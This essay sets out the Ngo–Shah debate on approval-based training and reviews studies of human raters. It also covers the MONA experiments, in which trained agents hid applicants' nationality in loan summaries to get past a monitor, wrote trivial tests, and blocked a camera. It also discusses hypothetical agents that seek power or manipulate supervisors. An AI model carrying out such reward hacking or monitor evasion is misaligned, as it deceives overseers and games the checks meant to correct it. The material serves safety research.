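The first-day rewards in the table are nonzero only because the rater is inconsistent. Someone who expects the best follow-up to the email to be worth 0.8 should have rated the email itself 0.8 and drawing 0.5. Both first-day rewards would then be zero, and the agent would receive its whole reward on the last day. So if a rater's approvals are consistent forecasts of the final result, the best plan is the same as under outcome supervision.

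If a rater marks down every lie on principle, rather than by forecasting its results, the formula gives a reward that penalizes lying whatever the outcome. Commenters on Ngo's essay pointed out that a reward defined on outcomes alone can't reproduce every set of approvals. One of them also showed that the equivalence proves little about danger. If every action is given a random score, the formula will still find a reward for which the resulting behavior is best, but nobody would expect an agent that follows random scores to start seeking power. Whether approval is dangerous depends on how the rater decides what to approve.

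Shah asked why anyone would make the conversion, since the agent already learns from approvals which steps deserve credit and would have to work that out again from the converted reward. Ngo agreed that the converted version would be harder to train on. In his view, the longer horizon becomes useful when the supervisor notices that an earlier rating was wrong and adds a later reward to correct it.

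### Berries and power

Ngo tested the safety argument on an agent that collects berries. If the agent's reward is the number of berries, it has reasons to pursue *instrumental goals* such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, which help with almost any other goal. Suppose a supervisor instead approves of each action according to how likely it seems to lead to more berries. A supervisor who correctly predicts that controlling more land would lead to more berries will approve of taking control of land. The agent then learns the same instrumental goals from the supervisor's forecasts.

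Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo answered that a supervisor giving ordinary rewards could penalize the same behavior if equally able to notice it. This seems right, so the berry example favors approval only if people notice more, or judge better, when they rate actions than when they set rewards, as Shah believes they do.

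Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, put the case for approval differently. He compared an agent that maximizes some imperfect measure of how much fun he has in a day with one that takes the actions he expects to lead to a fun day. The first might take over the world to maximize its measure. The second would become dangerous only if Turner favored the dangerous plan in a long series of nearly independent approvals. Ngo disagreed that the approvals would be nearly independent, because Turner would be asking the same question about every action, whether it leads to a fun day. A flaw in how he answers that question could therefore lead him to approve every step of the plan.

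### How errors spread

Shah's main argument for approval was that a small error in a reward can give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably won't. His example was an AI system that was supposed to race a boat in a video game but learned to go around in circles because that earned more points. A person rating its actions would not have approved of the circling. Shah granted that a person handing out the rewards would probably have stopped it too, but he thought people are better at rating actions than at setting rewards.

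The two-day project shows what he may have had in mind. Suppose that after a day of drawing, the agent could also file a misleading test report, which the rater would mistakenly score at 1. Nobody had foreseen this option, so the first-day approvals and rewards are still the ones in the table. The agent that maximizes total reward now starts by drawing, because 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 is more than 0.7. The agent that maximizes approval still sends the email, so it never can file the report. If the designer had known about the report, the formula would have subtracted its score on the first day and the two agents would still have acted alike, but the designer would presumably have corrected the score instead.

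Ngo replied that the error in the process that generates the approvals is what matters. If a forecasting rater believes that the report is excellent work, the rater will also approve of whatever leads to it. Drawing then gets a 1 on the first day, and the agent that maximizes approval draws as well. So approval protects against the mistake only if the rater doesn't carry it back to earlier steps, and a good forecaster would carry it back. Approval protects better against mistakes that the rater makes only when seeing the finished report.

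Ngo accepted that the two kinds of training differ if the agent can interfere with its scores directly. An ordinary agent has a reason to seek out chances to interfere, while an agent trained on near-term ratings learns at most to take the chances that come up. But he doubted that this difference matters in practice. With basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way of altering its own training code, so if one does alter it, it probably meant to. The task is then to keep that intention from forming, and he did not expect near-term ratings to help much.

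Ngo used another example to argue that an agent could more easily start manipulating its supervisors by accident. An agent has to write a bestselling novel but may submit only one paragraph at a time, so that no single submission is long enough to manipulate anyone. It plans a novel whose paragraphs together form pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor works out how the rest of the novel would go, and so encounters the propaganda in advance. The propaganda sways the supervisor slightly, so the paragraph gets a slightly higher rating, and training reinforces planning to manipulate the supervisor.

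A supervisor might predict that the novel will contain propaganda without imagining it in detail. Ngo objects that the supervisor then can't tell whether the propaganda would help make the novel a bestseller. He also expects useful forecasts to be detailed. If an agent is building a rocket, the supervisor has to know months in advance which nuts and bolts it will need in order to reward the agent for making them. Engineering usually requires more precision than persuasion, so he thinks a forecast detailed enough for the rocket would probably also be detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda.

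This is a good argument against raters who simulate the rest of the task. The MONA experiments give it some support, because ratings based on running the task forward brought back multi-step reward hacking. The argument is less convincing about a person who approves of a bolt because the drawing calls for it, without picturing the launch. That person judges the work done so far, and later manipulation can't affect a rating if the rater never imagines it.

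### Other ways to judge

Shah responded to the concern about the burden on the rater by saying that somebody has to predict which actions have good long-term effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. Normally the agent would do this, but we can't trust it to choose what people would consider good. So the rater has to do it, perhaps with the agent's help, unless someone finds another way to make the agent trustworthy. He agreed that this is a significant handicap if people can specify the right reward. Shah therefore more or less accepts that the rating is a forecast.

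Shah also questioned whether people usually judge by forecasting. In his experience, they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb they have learned, and predict consequences only when they have to think about something new. Most people reject the idea of killing one person to save five with that person's organs, and Shah doubted that they reach that judgment by predicting the outcomes and comparing them. Ngo thought instead that people think in terms of outcomes by default and are bad at scoring one step after another.

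Each description fits some raters. A senior engineer who reads a routine calculation is probably applying habits, and an investor who reads a business plan is probably forecasting. But Shah's own account limits his reply, because he says people turn to prediction when the situation is new. A highly capable agent will often propose things that nobody has a habit for, and the rating matters most for those proposals.

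Shah's last reply was that a rater stronger than the agent has more ways to judge. He mentioned two schemes for building such a rater. *Iterated amplification* breaks a hard evaluation into smaller questions, which AI assistants help to answer. In *debate*, two AI agents argue opposite sides before a judge, and the judge and one agent together rate the other. The combined rater is slow, so developers would use it to train a faster agent, which could be stronger than any person as long as it remained weaker than its rater. It could even find strategies that surprise people, if the rater would have come up with them. Shah conceded that a rater weaker than the agent would probably have to judge by consequences.

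Ngo said he too had mainly been considering supervisors more intelligent than the agent. He thought the answer would depend on what happens inside amplification, and he expected a judge in a debate about which action to take to benefit greatly from seeing how the actions turned out. It would count against his position if someone could describe good steps in thinking and reward them without considering where they lead, but he thought this would be very hard.

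Evan Hubinger, another participant, proposed leaving out the evaluation. In what he called *imitative amplification*, the overseer produces its own answer, and training makes the agent's answer more like it. Nobody rates how well the agent's action would work, so the agent has no rating to raise by manipulation. Ngo called this a reasonable point but didn't expect the method to compete with other ways of training. Shah added that the overseer presumably chooses its own actions because it thinks they serve long-term goals. If so, the overseer still makes a prediction, but about its own action instead of the agent's.

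### Raters who see the whole trajectory

Ngo objected that raters can't see even medium-term consequences. Shah first replied that they can, because the developer can let the agent finish, show the rater the whole trajectory, and then collect a separate approval for each action. Ngo called this *semi-myopia*, since the training algorithm still treats each step separately but the ratings are now made in hindsight.

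Ngo answered that this gives up the protection. If the agent's first ten actions together manipulate the supervisor into thinking that the resulting situation is wonderful, the supervisor will look back over the trajectory and rate all ten more highly, and training will reinforce them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning would do the same if the supervisor gave the tenth action a high reward. The effect is the same whether the agent or the supervisor does the *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. Semi-myopia may well make the agent more capable, but its defenders can't also claim that it removes the incentive for long manipulative plans.

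Shah explained that he had been comparing the two kinds of training on equal information. If a developer would wait until the end to give rewards, the rater should be allowed to wait that long to give approval. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't address the concern about manipulation. Shah agreed that a rater worried about manipulation over a given number of actions shouldn't let the trajectory run that long before rating.

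Five years later, the MONA paper agrees with Ngo on this, since its overseer must rate each action without seeing the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues don't deny that such a rating is a forecast, but they base their safety claim on the agent's incentives. They prove that their agent, when choosing an action, has an incentive to influence that action's rating but not later situations or ratings. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of these. Their agent may still gain by making a bad step look good, but not by using one step to set up a later bad one.

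### What both accept and where they part

Ngo and Shah agree that an agent trained on near-term ratings may still think about the long term. If the ratings are perfect estimates of Q, the agent does best by estimating Q for itself, which probably requires reasoning about consequences far in the future. In the two-day project, to work out why the email gets 0.7 and drawing only 0.6, an agent has to think about what it could do with the supplier's reply. Shah therefore did not count short-sighted thinking among the method's main benefits, and Ngo complained that nobody had defined such thinking very well.

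Christiano anticipated part of this in 2014, when he noted that Arthur might pursue goals internally to predict Hugh's ratings, even if its outward behavior is approval-directed. He suggested that approval could guide the internal steps too, so that Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Such an agent wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. But approval can't guide every step, because working out what Hugh would approve of also takes steps, and at some level a program just executes its next instruction.

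Shah summarized the main disagreement as whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences are, and Ngo broadly agreed with that summary. The answer probably depends on the rater's standard, since judging a step's promise requires a forecast but judging its validity or conformity does not. Ngo's argument is strongest for promise, and for new kinds of work where nobody has yet learned which procedures to trust.

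Even then, a step's results can't influence its foresight rating, because raters score the step before they know the results. Ngo would say that raters who forecast well enough to train a competent agent lose most of this protection, since the agent can try to influence their forecasts instead. How much is lost depends on how closely raters imagine the future when they score a step, and neither Ngo nor Shah had measurements of that. Ngo did not want to abandon near-term ratings, but he was more interested in adding some of them to training that relies mainly on outcomes.

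## What human raters do with and without outcome knowledge

Ngo and Shah relied mostly on examples in arguing about whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences, but several experiments also bear on the question. In some, people rate behavior without seeing what it led to, and researchers work out what the ratings depend on. In others, people judge identical decisions that ended well or badly, so any difference in the ratings must come from the ending.

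### Looking past the end of a clip

Many AI systems learn from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one, and an algorithm then looks for a reward that would explain the choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested two theories of how people choose. Most earlier work assumed that people compare *partial return*, the reward the agent collects during the clip. The alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available. If nothing in the task is random,

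regret = V*(start) − (reward during the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a situation if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A clip of perfect play has zero regret, however little reward the agent collects in it.

The partial return and regret theories predict different preferences between two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far. The second has less regret, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer it. To prefer it, a viewer has to think about a crash that neither clip shows.

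The researchers recruited people online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, depending on the road surface. Participants played a few rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

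Regret predicted the preferences better than partial return did. The researchers scored each theory by its average loss, which is lower when the theory gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, while partial return had 0.62 and regret had 0.57. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, so even regret left a lot unexplained. In a more direct test, the researchers compared pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. When the researchers trained agents on the human preferences, the regret theory led to near-optimal driving more often with small samples, and both theories did well with large ones.

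This partly supports Ngo, because people took account of what would happen next without being asked. But forecasting was easy for them, since they had just learned the rules, had practiced on the same map, and could see the destination.

### Adding up ratings that are not rewards

A clip's regret is the negative sum of its steps' advantages, if advantage is measured against the best possible choice instead of the agent's usual one. A model that learns to score steps from preferences based on regret therefore learns advantages. Developers often treat these scores as rewards and train an agent to maximize their total. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out the consequences of this mistake.

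Maximizing the total score does little harm if the scores are exact. The best step in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so the agent still takes the best step each time. But comparisons between clips of equal length depend only on the difference between their total scores. If a model adds 0.1 to the score of every step, both totals rise by the same amount and the predicted preference stays the same, so the data can't determine where zero should be.

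Suppose a model scores every step of the aircraft project exactly 0.1 too high. The best step scores 0.1, and a pointless detour with a true advantage of −0.05 scores 0.05. An agent that adds up its scores can keep increasing its total by taking detours, so it will never finish the part. If every score is 0.1 too low instead, ten excellent steps total −1. The agent will abandon the project, because doing so has a true advantage of −0.3 and scores only −0.4.

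Knox and colleagues found this pattern in simulations, using artificial preferences generated from regret. An agent that maximizes its total score does best never to finish if any loop, a sequence of steps that returns it to where it started, has a positive total. It does best to finish if every loop has a negative total. In 1,080 training runs, they compared such an agent with one that took the highest-scoring step each time. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the difference was in the predicted direction in 73 of them. Showing the model clips that continue with zero reward after the task has ended moved the scores closer to the correct zero point but didn't remove the problem.

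The simpler remedy is never to add up the scores, which is how the training that Ngo called myopic already works. Knox and colleagues think this may also explain why training on human preferences has worked so well for chatbots. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task, so the agent can't raise its total score by prolonging the conversation.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

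The delivery experiment compared each choice with the best possible one. Someone who trains a learner over time may instead compare each choice with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green, alright dogs detoured around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

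Each dog was scripted to do the task twice in its usual way, which was bad, alright or good, and then to take the alright route the third time. The first step of the third attempt was therefore the same for everyone, but its average rating was +9.8 from people with a bad dog, −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good one. People praised the step as an improvement on bad behavior and punished it otherwise.

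MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that advantage, measured against what the learner usually does, is a good model of human feedback. It accounts for several sensible habits of trainers, such as praising a skill less once the learner has mastered it, or rewarding a mediocre step at first and punishing it later. But it doesn't fit every result. The step was nothing new for an alright dog, so its advantage should have been about zero, but it got the lowest average rating of the three. That rating was clearly below zero, though its difference from the good dogs' rating was not statistically significant. Perhaps people were annoyed that the dog had learned nothing from two rounds of feedback.

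The researchers used this idea to build a training algorithm called COACH, which adjusts the agent in proportion to the feedback and needs no separate estimate of value. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

If people rate this way, stored ratings go out of date. A "good" label given when the agent was a beginner may mislead a more skilled version of it. An agent can also unlearn a behavior after the trainer stops praising it, as MacGlashan and colleagues describe for an older algorithm that read feedback as a fixed score for each action. To compare an action with the agent's usual behavior, raters need to know what that behavior is. Trainers learn this by watching, but someone who sees only one proposed email can't tell whether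 it is better or worse than what the agent normally sends.

### Ratings that do not match the rater's forecasts

Both lines of research fit a theory in which people rate steps partly by where they lead. Evidence from medicine suggests that experienced raters may not rate this way. *Appropriateness of Care*, a RAND study, compared two methods of judging when endarterectomy, an operation to clear a blocked artery, is appropriate. In one, physicians gave an overall judgment. In the other, eight physicians estimated the likelihood of outcomes such as a stroke with and without the operation, and the researchers used those estimates to calculate how appropriate it was in 45 clinical situations. The two methods agreed significantly for only two of the eight physicians. The correlations ranged from 0.45 down to −0.38, so some physicians tended to favor the operation more where their own forecasts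 supported it less.

Shah's view that people mostly judge by learned habits would explain this. Or the physicians may have understood the consequences better than they could express in numbers. Their overall ratings depended on the patient's condition far more consistently than their forecasts did, and they tended to predict poor results for very ill patients with or without an operation. Either way, asking experts for explicit forecasts would not have reproduced their ratings.

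### Good decisions that end badly

Every move in the delivery task had a fixed result, so luck played no part. Knox and colleagues suspect that where luck matters, people can judge either the decision or its result, and that their training or the rating interface may influence which they judge. Psychologists have studied the tendency to judge by results since the 1980s as *outcome bias*, which means letting the result affect a judgment of the decision when the result provides no relevant information about the decision.

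Baron and Hershey (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988) asked 20 students to judge a series of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. This probably understates the effect, because each student judged both versions of a case and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

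Students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles, and told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel determined the results. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, so the gamble's result affected ratings even when he didn't gamble.

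After the first experiment, the researchers asked eight of the students whether the result should count when rating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the result, but all four had rated the decisions with good results higher.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They published their analysis plan in advance. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the result should count. Only 44 said it should not, and even they rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher, though this estimate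 is rough because the group was so small. Telling raters to ignore the outcome may therefore help, but it probably won't eliminate the outcome's effect on their ratings.

### Physicians who rate identical care

Experts show the same tendency in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

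Neither this study nor the bypass experiments included raters who knew nothing about the outcome, so they can't show whether good outcomes raise ratings or bad ones lower them. Two studies of emergency care included such a group. In *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011), 587 physicians rated six scenarios. For care of middling quality, knowing the outcome shifted the rating by about one grade, for instance from "average" to "good". The shift was smaller when the care was clearly good or bad, and good outcomes raised ratings more than bad ones lowered them.

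In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave four of the same cases to 191 Dutch physicians. For a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. For the other three, the table shows the share of physicians who called the care adequate, and how likely a bad outcome seemed to those who weren't told how the case ended.

| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome | Estimated risk of a bad outcome, none given |
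|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% | 15% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% | 32% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% | 49% |

In the abdominal case, a bad outcome halved the share of physicians who approved of the care. It also raised their estimate of the risk from 15% to 32%. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that a known result was more predictable than it was. Through this bias, the outcome also affects the rating indirectly, because care looks worse if the danger seems to have been obvious.

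The figures also allow a rough test of whether physicians who don't know the outcome guess it. If they do, their approval rate should be an average of the rates after good and bad outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome seems. For the abdominal case this predicts 0.85 × 88% + 0.15 × 44%, or about 81%, and the actual rate was 84%. The predicted rate is 32% for the injury case and 15% for the chest pain case, and the actual rates were 31% and 8%. All three predictions fall within the margins of error. Plaum and colleagues did not make this comparison, and three cases with about 60 physicians per group can't establish much. Physicians who judged the care on its merits could have produced similar numbers. But the results are compatible with Ngo's view that people who can't see the outcome guess it.

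Asking raters to discuss the process doesn't stop the outcome from affecting their grades. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to grade the reasoning in six cases. In one, the trainee assumed that a breathless patient had pneumonia and never considered a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovered on antibiotics or got worse because of the clot. The trainee made the same mistake in both versions, but the average grade across the six cases was 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, on a scale where 6 is a pass. Yet 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the process, so someone who read only the comments would have thought the grades were too. The supervisors graded each trainee again after writing their feedback, and the grades did not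 change significantly.

Van Sassen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which physicians found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Raters in the mathematics experiments had a similar task, since they had to find the first mistake in a solution and knew the correct answer. Mathematics is probably less vulnerable to this bias, since the emergency studies found less of it where quality was clear. The bias is more likely to matter for debatable steps, such as an agent's decision to answer without searching once more.

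### Answering for process or for results

Managers face a similar choice between asking people to justify how they reached a judgment (*process accountability*) and holding them responsible for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied both for decades, told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability nearly always affects how people make decisions, but not always for the better. One danger, Beck notes, is that people adopt the views of whoever will judge them.

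This worry applies to process supervision, where the AI is in the employee's position. An employee who answers only for process has a reason to learn what the reviewer regards as good process, and training on step ratings similarly favors steps that match the rater's views. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes two errors people make when conditions change, following the rules too closely and departing from them too far. A reviewer who rewards conformity guards against the second error but may encourage the first. If the bolt supplier's published figures are wrong, an agent that has learned to do what engineers normally do might never send the email.

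Earlier research mostly warned that holding people accountable for outcomes tends to worsen their judgment. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), which Tetlock co-wrote, qualifies that warning. The researchers randomly assigned over a thousand people to different kinds of accountability or to none, then had them make forecasts for ten months. They report that outcome accountability had long-term benefits in an uncertain and changing environment. Ten months is long enough for many forecasts to come true or fail, so participants could learn from their results. Luck limits how much anyone can learn this way. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse.

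### From patients and gridworlds to AI steps

None of these raters were judging an AI agent on a long task. The delivery van's raters knew what each of the 100 squares on its map was worth, while a rater of the bolt email has no comparable information. Raters of AI agents will probably look ahead too, since people did so without being asked, but their forecasts may be less accurate. Raters who can't picture the rest of the project may rely on what engineers usually do, as the physicians perhaps relied on usual practice with endarterectomy.

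The outcome bias experiments also differ from agent tasks in how much the raters know. Baron and Hershey gave their raters every relevant probability, so the result could add nothing. They point out that a result is legitimate evidence if the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, and raters of AI agents are often in this position. If a program crashes after the agent edits it, the rater may discover a mistake in the edit that they had overlooked, and should then lower the rating. Some of the difference between foresight and hindsight ratings will therefore be a real improvement, but we can't tell how much from the medical figures.

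Training also uses many ratings, whereas a malpractice case depends on one. Suppose raters give a step one extra point out of ten whenever the project succeeds, about the difference that van Sassen and colleagues found. Over thousands of projects, luck mostly cancels out, leaving a small bonus for steps that make success more likely. That may be useful, since ratings of validity and conformity can neglect progress. But steps that only make the project look successful, such as the flattering phrase in the bolt email, get the same bonus, and raters who give it may sincerely explain their ratings in terms of process.

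AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, advises against revealing the outcome to people who classify diagnostic mistakes, and recommends that an independent panel make a structured assessment of the care. A developer can do the same by collecting foresight ratings, which raters give without knowing the outcome. However, these raters cannot learn from later evidence, and if they are asked whether the email was a good idea, they will probably guess at the reply. The developer could reduce the guessing by asking a narrower question, such as whether any dimension in the current design depends on how the bolts were tempered. An engineer can check that in the drawings on the first morning.

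## Predicted and observed outcomes as training signals

A rater who guesses at the supplier's reply is forecasting, as Ngo said raters must. But rewards based on forecasts encourage different strategies from rewards based on observed outcomes. Suppose the flattering phrase in the bolt email raises the chance of a passing part from 63% to 70%, because it wins a friend who later vouches for a weak part. A rater who doesn't foresee the friendship forecasts 63% with or without the phrase. The rater may still prefer the flattering version for other reasons.

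Good strategies also go unrewarded if the rater doesn't know they work. If a certain question makes suppliers check their records more carefully, but the rater has never noticed this, the agent earns nothing extra for asking it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in MONA, their 2025 training method. They compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Other oversight researchers try to light a larger area. MONA instead removes the agent's incentive to use strategies outside the lit area, including any excellent ones.

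### Short-sighted optimization and far-sighted approval

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + V(s'),

where r is the immediate reward and V(s') is the value of the next situation, s'. The second term makes the agent far-sighted, and the training algorithm learns it from the rewards that actually follow. MONA trains the agent to maximize

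r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

instead. Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The training algorithm no longer looks ahead, so any foresight that training rewards has to come from the overseer.

This requires only a small change to the software. After the agent finishes a task, the program cuts the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on each step as if it were a whole task. Step ratings alone don't have this effect, because if an ordinary algorithm adds them up over the task, the agent can still gain by accepting a slightly lower rating now to set up a much higher one later.

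The cut is meant to stop *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes two or more steps that earn a high total reward only in combination. For example, an agent that writes its own tests might write very easy ones and then write bad code that passes them. In the other kind, *single-step reward hacking*, an agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as telling a user what the user wants to hear.

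Farquhar and colleagues prove their theorem about the agent's incentives using a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the decision. For an ordinary agent, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward, whereas for a MONA agent they end at the two rewards for the current step. The short proof relies on the diagram having no arrow from later events back to the approval.

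The theorem is about what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee good behavior. A harmful plan might look best to the overseer at every step. An agent might also acquire goals that training never rewarded, and use a single step to commit its later selves to those goals. The researchers call the second possibility a reasonable concern and credit it largely to Ngo's essay.

### The loan task

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reviews invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It first reads an application and summarizes the relevant factors, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on that summary. A separate fixed copy of the model monitors the summaries and deducts up to 1 point if they mention or hint at the applicant's nationality. The decision earns 1 point if it matches the label in the data and loses 1 if it doesn't.

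The researchers built the labels so that nationality would be tempting. They first marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses, and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and everyone else English. Cash flow therefore agrees with the label 70% of the time, and nationality 100% of the time. An agent that goes by cash flow averages

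0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

points per decision, while one that goes by nationality can average 1. The designers want the fairer 0.4, so a score well above that suggests that the agent is using nationality.

The researchers trained one set of agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same ratings for both. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either set. Yet the ordinary agents' decisions were nearly perfect, while the MONA agents' decisions scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same label, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores stayed about the same. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the summary in a form that the monitor missed. Conveying nationality earns no reward until the second step uses it, and MONA doesn't pass the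 second step's reward back to the first.

The monitor itself made little difference. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agents still concealed nationality. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention it before training.

A coding task gave a similar result. The agent wrote ten tests and then a program, and an AI rater scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Agents trained the ordinary way repeated one trivial test ten times and wrote programs that did little more than pass it. MONA agents passed fewer of their own tests but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

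Farquhar and colleagues classify the first-step ratings in both tasks as predictions of how useful a step will be. However, the monitor only checks a rule, and the test rater only checks correctness, so their ratings are closer to ratings of conformity and validity. That gives Shah some support, since MONA agents improved with raters that did hardly any forecasting. But the tasks are only two steps long, and an agent working through a three-day project would need much more guidance from its ratings.

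### Approval from running the task forward

If forecasting is hard, a developer might prefer to have a computer run the next step and observe the result. The researchers tried this on the loan task. They had a frozen model, one that no longer learns, read each summary and make the decision, then used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. Training remained short-sighted, and the agent couldn't coordinate with its future self because another model took the second step.

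The hacking returned anyway, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to favor one nationality. Changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. This required no intent on the frozen model's part, because it responded predictably to wording, and wording that brought its decisions closer to the labels earned a higher approval. The theorem requires that later events not affect the approval, and the rollout had made them affect it again. *Rollout labels*, which many developers use to train AI graders for mathematics, also score a step by running the task forward.

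Whether this counts as multi-step hacking is debatable, since the agent being trained takes only one of the two steps. In an appendix, the researchers passed the ordinary agents' summaries from different stages of training to a frozen decision maker. Early in training, the frozen model scored nearly as well as the agents, so the hack relied on how such a model already reads a summary. The appendix calls this a "single-step" hack. Later, the agents did much better than the frozen model, so their two steps had adapted to each other. Approval from a frozen model can reward only the single-step kind. Whichever term applies, training reinforced an effect that no overseer had foreseen or approved.

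This is the best evidence so far for Ngo's worry about raters who simulate the rest of a task. In his example of the novel, imagining the later paragraphs sways the supervisor. Here the simulation only has to produce a good score. The rater doesn't have to find the simulation persuasive or ask where the score came from.

### Noisy forecasts in a gridworld

A human overseer's forecasts will often be wrong, and Farquhar and colleagues tested how much these errors matter in a simpler setting. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a point for every box, so it can score twice if it first blocks the camera's view with one of the boxes.

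To simulate an overseer, the researchers took a policy that solves the task as intended, computed the value of each situation under that policy, and added random noise. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent itself could optimize. A one-step horizon is MONA, and a horizon as long as the task is ordinary reinforcement learning.

With exact approval, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted. As the noise increased, it failed the task more often, and a longer horizon helped it recover. But when the horizon was too long, the agent blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave strong performance without any hacking. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval, so poor forecasts can be worse for safety than none.

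In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA stopped the blocking in about as many steps as it takes to teach a new agent the intended behavior. MONA can therefore undo the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

Random noise understates the risk from human error, because it favors the hack no more often than it opposes it. People's errors tend to be biased in one direction, as the physicians' were when they knew how a case had ended. If an overseer consistently thinks that blocking the camera looks like good preparation, a one-step agent will learn to block it. The safe range of horizons is also easy to find in a gridworld because the researchers can see every hack, but a developer who could do that would have less need for MONA.

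*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same gridworld. Heath confirmed the main contrast in the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, with hacking in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and 0.0% after MONA. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. One model predicted how likely a step was to belong to intended behavior, another predicted the same for hacking, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval.

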